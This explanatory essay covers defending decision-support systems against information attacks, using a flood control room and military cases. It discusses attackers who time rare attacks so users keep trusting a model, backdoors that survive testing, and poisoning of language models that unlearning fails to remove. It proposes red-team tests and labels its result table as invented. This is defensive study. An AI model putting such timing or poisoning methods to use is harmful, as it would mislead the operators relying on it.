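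People also tend to believe what they are told. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems*, a review by Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2025), cites evidence that this tendency doesn't depend on how busy they are. Giving the officer fewer tasks may therefore give her time to check but won't make her more sceptical. Repetition makes a statement seem truer, so copied posts can mislead her as well as the language model. Most of these studies ask people to judge whether headlines are true, which is a poor guide to how they will act. In one study, people shared 16 per cent of the headlines they had identified as false.

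In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo about military use, Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect over-reliance to be worst when software combines several steps of analysis into one recommendation. They also warn of deskilling, in which people who always defer to a machine lose the ability to do the work themselves. An officer who hasn't read a river gauge in five years will struggle when the fallback is a gauge and a printed table.

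### Attacks that lower trust

An opponent can also try to make people stop using a system that works. In an experiment that Zhuoran Lu and colleagues published in 2023, people's trust in an AI model fell most when the attack caused errors on questions they were confident they could answer themselves. This makes sense, because people notice a machine's mistake only when they know the right answer. In the control room, an opponent could make the software report a dry street as flooded when the officer can see that street on a camera. The error would do no direct damage, but she might then doubt the forecast for the embankment, which she can't check.

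According to *Position*, attacks meant to mislead stop working if they cause obvious errors, because users no longer rely on the model. An opponent who wants to mislead therefore has to leave the model accurate for a while, so that people relax their checks, and then attack rarely. In the paper's simulations, well-timed attacks were more effective than frequent ones. The simulated users followed assumed rules for gaining and losing trust, so real officers may behave differently. An opponent who wants to destroy trust, by contrast, succeeds if a few obvious errors make users stop relying on the model.

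Operators can avoid losing trust in the whole system after one error by tracking reliability separately for each output. If the image classifier misreads a camera image in the rain, that is weak evidence against a forecast based on gauges. A display with a single reliability score for the whole system would show both as less reliable.

### NATO planners and a fabricated video

In late 2025, experienced military planners in a NATO experiment reportedly ordered an attack on a fictional region because of a fabricated news video. The account comes from Reality Defender, a company that sells software for detecting deepfakes, which are AI-made recordings that imitate real people or events. Rauschenbach writes in *Reality Defender Joins NATO's Cognitive Warfare Experimentation* that the planners received detailed, verified reports that no threat was imminent, along with the company's deepfakes and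 misleading analysis tools, but "repeatedly ignored accurate reporting in favor of a single fabricated video".

NATO's public accounts don't confirm this result. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *GLOW 2025* (2025) lists a September experiment called "Cognitive Impact of Artificial Intelligence", with eight supporting experts and three companies, from France, Britain and the United States. This is probably the same project, since Reality Defender is American, but NATO names no company and reports no finding. The programme ended with an event in Istanbul in October, but neither NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO's Innovation Continuum 2025 Culminates in SHINE Event* (2025) nor NCIA's *Innovation Continuum 2025 successfully wraps up in Türkiye* (2025) mentions the deepfakes. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Scaling Innovation Across the Alliance* (2026) doesn't include them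 in its four examples of results either, although it lists cognitive warfare as a topic for 2026.

The company's account omits the number of planners and teams, how many ordered the attack, how long they had, and whether a comparison group worked without the video. If a single team made one joint decision, the result would be compatible with anywhere from 2.5 to 100 per cent of such teams ordering the attack. A comparison group is important because planners in an exercise usually expect something to happen, and some might have ordered action without seeing the video. The misleading analysis tools could also have contributed to the decision.

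Rauschenbach concludes that deepfakes combined with time pressure lead to poor decisions, that training was not at fault, and that armed forces need automatic detection at every level. To support these conclusions, the experiment would have needed comparison groups with more time, with different training and with a detector, but she mentions none. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness* adds that the planners were no better than anyone else at recognising deepfakes, although the company's post does not compare them with any other group.

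The result is still plausible, since it fits the trials with doctors and volunteers. A better experiment could give 20 teams the reports alone and another 20 both the reports and the video. If four teams with the reports alone ordered an attack and 12 with the video did, the difference would be 40 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 12 to 68. The size of the effect would therefore remain uncertain even with 40 teams, and few armed forces can spare that many experienced planners.

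### Distrusting everything

The head of US Special Operations Command, Admiral Frank Bradley, warned in August 2026 that simple AI tools are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. According to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, he said this would affect both military operations and the country's ability to unite against an attack. An unnamed counter-intelligence official expected every source of information to become "increasingly suspect". These are informed opinions that are not backed by measurements. In the case of the Chinese ship a few months earlier, commanders trusted a digital report too much, so one organisation can have both too much and too little confidence in digital information.

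Bradley credited quickly shared intelligence with the rescue of a downed F-15 pilot in April and didn't recommend using less data. He argued that exposing hostile behaviour early and credibly gives an advantage. A former State Department official told Defense One that this had become harder because the government had dismantled offices that tracked foreign influence. The official added that analysts elsewhere might keep quiet because raising such concerns would not help their careers. A control room can similarly discourage reports of suspicious data if it blames people for false alarms.

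General distrust can do as much damage as a successful lie. In the earlier example, four independent reports of a breach each multiplied the odds by five, raising the probability from 1 to 86 per cent. If, after months of fakes, the officer treats every public report as nearly worthless and multiplies the odds by only 1.5 for each one, four genuine reports raise the probability to only 4.9 per cent. That is below the 9 per cent at which evacuating is better than ignoring the warning, so she would ignore a real breach even if the opponent had falsified nothing about this flood.

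*The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept* (Krewson, 2025) opens with the chemical attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013. Pictures of the victims reached the world within hours, but Syria's government and Russia blamed the rebels. Governments that accepted the pictures as genuine still had to establish who had fired the rockets.

### Displays and procedures

A popular remedy for over-reliance on AI is to make people think before they see its advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to choose ingredients that would lower the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. In some versions of the task, participants had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation immediately, but they disliked these versions most.

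Deciding first can also make people reject good advice. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this approach with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. The extra step didn't slow them down, though, which matters when a decision is due in half an hour. A control room could ask the officer to write "evacuate", "prepare" or "wait" from the raw gauge readings before showing her the recommendation. If the two differed, the control room should require a call to someone outside the room, since the radiologists who decided first were less likely to seek a second opinion on their own.

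Warnings that are too general have the same weakness. Allred and colleagues cite evidence that a warning reduces people's tendency to believe a statement just because they have heard it before. But Katherine Clayton and colleagues found in 2020 that a general warning about misleading news also lowered belief in true headlines. A notice such as "Four of these five posts share the same text" avoids much of this problem because it doesn't cast doubt on the gauges, and it also shows the officer what to check.

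Showing the NATO planners an AI detector's verdict would have helped if the detector had flagged the video. But a "no manipulation found" label could make people trust genuine footage of the wrong event, so the display should separately show what is known about where and when the footage was filmed.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways instead recommend that a human carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage, and that one named individual be accountable for each engagement. The 18th Airborne Corps aims to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, so it would need many more people, or would have to make fewer decisions, to review each target carefully. If the named individual didn't have enough time to check the target, naming them would mostly establish whom to blame for a mistake.

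Training works better if people practise a procedure. *Bias Vs. Bots*, a proposal for training officers, argues that awareness of cognitive attacks isn't enough and that officers need to learn specific methods. The doctors' results also suggest this. Allred and colleagues report that people got better at recognising falsehoods when prompted to consider whether they were avoiding information that contradicted their beliefs, but not when they only read accurate information. The duty officer's prompt could be "Which reading would change my mind, and have I looked at it?" Exercises should also include nights when a strange report turns out to be true, or staff will learn to assume that such reports are always false.

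### A test with an opponent

The Atlantic Council warns that military AI creates more room for human error and miscalculation. Testing the model alone can't measure that risk, so the test also has to include the staff, their telephone communication and the time limits they work under.

The testers choose the easiest attack from the input inventory for each aim. For the control room, these might be a stolen gateway login to mislead, a burst of 30 reports to delay, jamming to deny and an obvious camera error to destroy trust. They add the false items to recordings of past nights, on a copy of the system that is not connected to the real one. The crew has to make the calls and reach a decision in the time it would have had on the night. The person playing the lock-keeper takes as long to answer as the real one normally does.

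At least half of the nights should contain no attack, and the crew shouldn't know which nights those are, because people who expect an attack become unusually suspicious. A crew can play each night only once, since afterwards it knows how the night ended. The testers therefore assign crews at random to work with or without the defence.

In the next round, the attackers see the results and the alarm thresholds, adapt their attacks, and try again with the same budget on nights they haven't used before. This round is essential because a defence that stops fixed attacks can fail against adapted ones, as most of the language model defences did.

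Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that a backdoor can stay hidden throughout the tests, so even a good result doesn't prove that the language model is uncompromised. The testers can't search for every trigger, but they can replace some of the model's summaries with false ones and see whether the crew notices. Afterwards they have to label and lock away all the false material, such as reports of an invented flood, so that the next forecasting model doesn't learn from it.

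The most important measures are wrong decisions, added delay and the share of genuine reports that the defence rejects. The following results are invented. The defence being tested withholds a red recommendation until two independent sources have confirmed the danger. Each set of 40 nights includes 12 real floods. As before, a needless evacuation counts as a loss of 10 and a missed flood as a loss of 100, and an evacuation ordered after the deadline counts as a missed flood.

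| | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| **40 nights with an attack** | | |
| Needless evacuations | 12 | 3 |
| Floods missed through a wrong judgement | 4 | 1 |
| Evacuations ordered too late | 1 | 3 |
| Average loss per night | 15.5 | 10.75 |
| **40 nights without an attack** | | |
| Needless evacuations | 3 | 2 |
| Floods missed through a wrong judgement | 1 | 1 |
| Evacuations ordered too late | 0 | 1 |
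| Average loss per night | 3.25 | 5.5 |
| **All nights** | | |
| Median time to a decision | 14 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Genuine reports rejected | 3% | 9% |

The defence cuts wrong judgements under attack from 16 to 4, which a supplier could advertise as a 75 per cent reduction in successful deception, but late evacuations rise from one to four over all 80 nights. The defence reduces losses by 4.75 per night with an attack and increases them by 2.25 per night without one, so it is worth having only if more than 2.25/(4.75 + 2.25), or 32 per cent, of flood warnings come with an attack. For most towns the share is probably far lower.

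However, this verdict depends on a single late evacuation. If that crew had been two minutes faster, the average loss when there was no attack would have been lower with the defence (3) than without it. Twelve floods are too few to settle the matter, because even if no evacuation had been late, the true rate could be as high as 22 per cent. To show that it is below 2 per cent, the town would need about 150 floods without a late evacuation. No town can stage that many with its own staff, but a computer can draw thousands of combinations from the measured call times and count how often the second confirmation comes too late.

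The town could also change the defence instead of choosing between these two versions. The software could show a red recommendation immediately, clearly marked as unconfirmed, and let the officer start reversible preparations while staff sought confirmation. This might prevent most of the late evacuations, but the new version would need its own test because an opponent could exploit the preparations too.

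### What public programmes have released

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs a programme called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). It aims to build an exemplary red team, a group of testers who play the opponent, to assess the AI in military systems such as autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft. The team is meant to combine attacks on AI models with physical, cyber and electronic attacks. This approach suits decision support, where an opponent may jam one data stream and falsify another. But DARPA's public description covers only aims and methods, with no failure rates or tested defences that a control room could use.

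An earlier DARPA programme, GARD, released tools that anyone can use, including Armory, open-source software for running the same attacks against different models and defences. A town could use these tools to test whether a camera classifier fails under attack, but it would still have to add its crew and a deadline to the test.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways call for more of this work, including simulated "military ranges" with time-pressured scenarios. They also point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover decision support systems. A new Pentagon team is to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more testing to start before the team finishes.

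### Recovering during and after the flood (invented example)

Suppose the officer orders the evacuation at 02:28, and five minutes later a CUSUM alarm shows that the gauges have been reading 20 cm too low since 02:10. The river is still rising, and although the evacuation was right, other decisions that night may have been wrong.

The control room first isolates the affected data stream. The gauges share a gateway, so removing only the one that raised the alarm would leave possibly false readings from the other 11 in the forecast. The software should stop using the readings but keep recording them, since investigators will need them and they may turn out to be correct. Somebody also saves a copy of the system's state before anyone restarts it. An opponent may have triggered the alarm to get good data removed, so a second person should soon check the readings against the painted marks on the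 bridge to confirm that the isolation was justified.

The staff then switch to the fallback mode they prepared before the season. They should announce the change aloud and on every screen, or one colleague may keep quoting the forecast while another works from the printed table.

The next step is to find the decisions that the false readings affected. The search has to start from the earliest time the intruder could have changed something, which may be long before the alarm. If the stolen login was first used at 01:40, every forecast since then is suspect. The signed ledger lists the forecasts and summaries that drew on the gauges. Rerunning the forecasts without those readings shows which recommendations change, and the officer looks first at the decisions she can still reverse. If she sent two buses away at 02:15 because the water seemed to be falling, she needs to recall them urgently,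 but she can leave a needlessly closed car park until morning.

After an attack, people's beliefs need correcting as well as the records. Allred and colleagues describe the continued influence effect, in which false information keeps shaping people's judgement after they learn it is false. A bus driver who was told that the water is falling may still drive as if it were, even after learning that the report was false. The correction should give the true level and explain the false one, because people give up a false belief more easily when they have something to replace it with.

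The next step is to warn others who may use the same gauge readings, such as neighbouring towns, the national weather service and the fire brigade. The first message shouldn't wait for a complete investigation. A useful warning identifies the affected data stream and period, states which data is unaffected and gives a time for the next update. "Do not trust the flood data" would be faster to write but could make people ignore sound warnings. Recipients also need to authenticate the message, since an attacker could easily use a forged warning to make them discard good data.

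Staff restore the system last. They replace the stolen login and the gauges' keys, go back to a copy from before the break-in and check each gauge by hand. The false readings may still affect numbers calculated from them, such as the Kalman filter's estimate, the running sums and the weights for each source's past accuracy, so staff have to reset these too. The repaired system should then run beside the fallback for a while without influencing decisions, and the testers should repeat the attack that succeeded. If the forecasting model was trained on the false readings, the town has to retrain it on clean data or return to an earlier version.

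### Poisoned material that others have copied

Retraining one model solves the town's problem, but others may have copied the data by then. Samuel White, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, argues in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that poisoned data rarely stays within one military system. Armed forces and civilian organisations share and reuse data sets, so an operation against a targeting system may also affect infrastructure or humanitarian aid. The article is an opinion piece about law and documents no case of such spread.

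Two datasets that nobody meant as an attack illustrate part of his argument. In 2019 Microsoft and Duke University withdrew two large collections of pictures of people after criticism over privacy. Researchers kept using copies and derived collections, because taking down the original page didn't delete what others had already downloaded. An opponent's false data would spread in the same way, and nobody would have a list of everyone who had downloaded it.

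Deleting a false document from a search index takes seconds, but a trained model has no separate entry for each document, because training on each one slightly adjusts the same parameters. White considers poisoned data extremely difficult, and sometimes impossible, to remove from a model. Some developers hope to avoid full retraining with machine unlearning, which changes a finished model to cancel the effect of chosen data. In 2024 Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of poisoning, even with a fairly large amount of computing.

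Splitting the training data beforehand makes retraining cheaper. A developer divides it into S parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. A false item then affects only one of the models. But if k false items are spread at random, the expected share of models that need retraining is

1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵏ.

With 20 parts, one false item affects 5 per cent of the models and five affect 23 per cent. The 250 documents that poisoned a language model in the earlier experiment would affect practically all the models. If the developer sorts the data by supplier instead, 250 false items from one supplier affect a single model. Sorting by supplier requires good provenance records, and each model is usually less accurate because it learns from less data. Developers also don't normally split the data this way when they train large language models, so a town that buys one can't ask the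 developer to retrain a single part.

Civilian users may not find out that their data is false. Suppose the town's archive sends the false river levels to a national database every month. An insurer uses them to set premiums, the ambulance service to plan routes around flooded roads, and another town to train its own forecast. The levels are 20 cm too low, so all three underestimate the danger, and none would connect a bad result two years later with a stolen login at somebody else's gateway. The law offers them little protection in peacetime. White points out that the law of armed conflict applies only once a conflict exists, while states would mostly poison data before one begins.

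The town can limit the spread by holding back data from any disputed night until someone has checked it, and by keeping a list of who receives the rest. When it finds an error later, it can publish a signed notice with the hashes of the false files, so users can search for exact copies. To help users find converted or merged copies, the notice should also give the gauge numbers, the dates and the size of the error.
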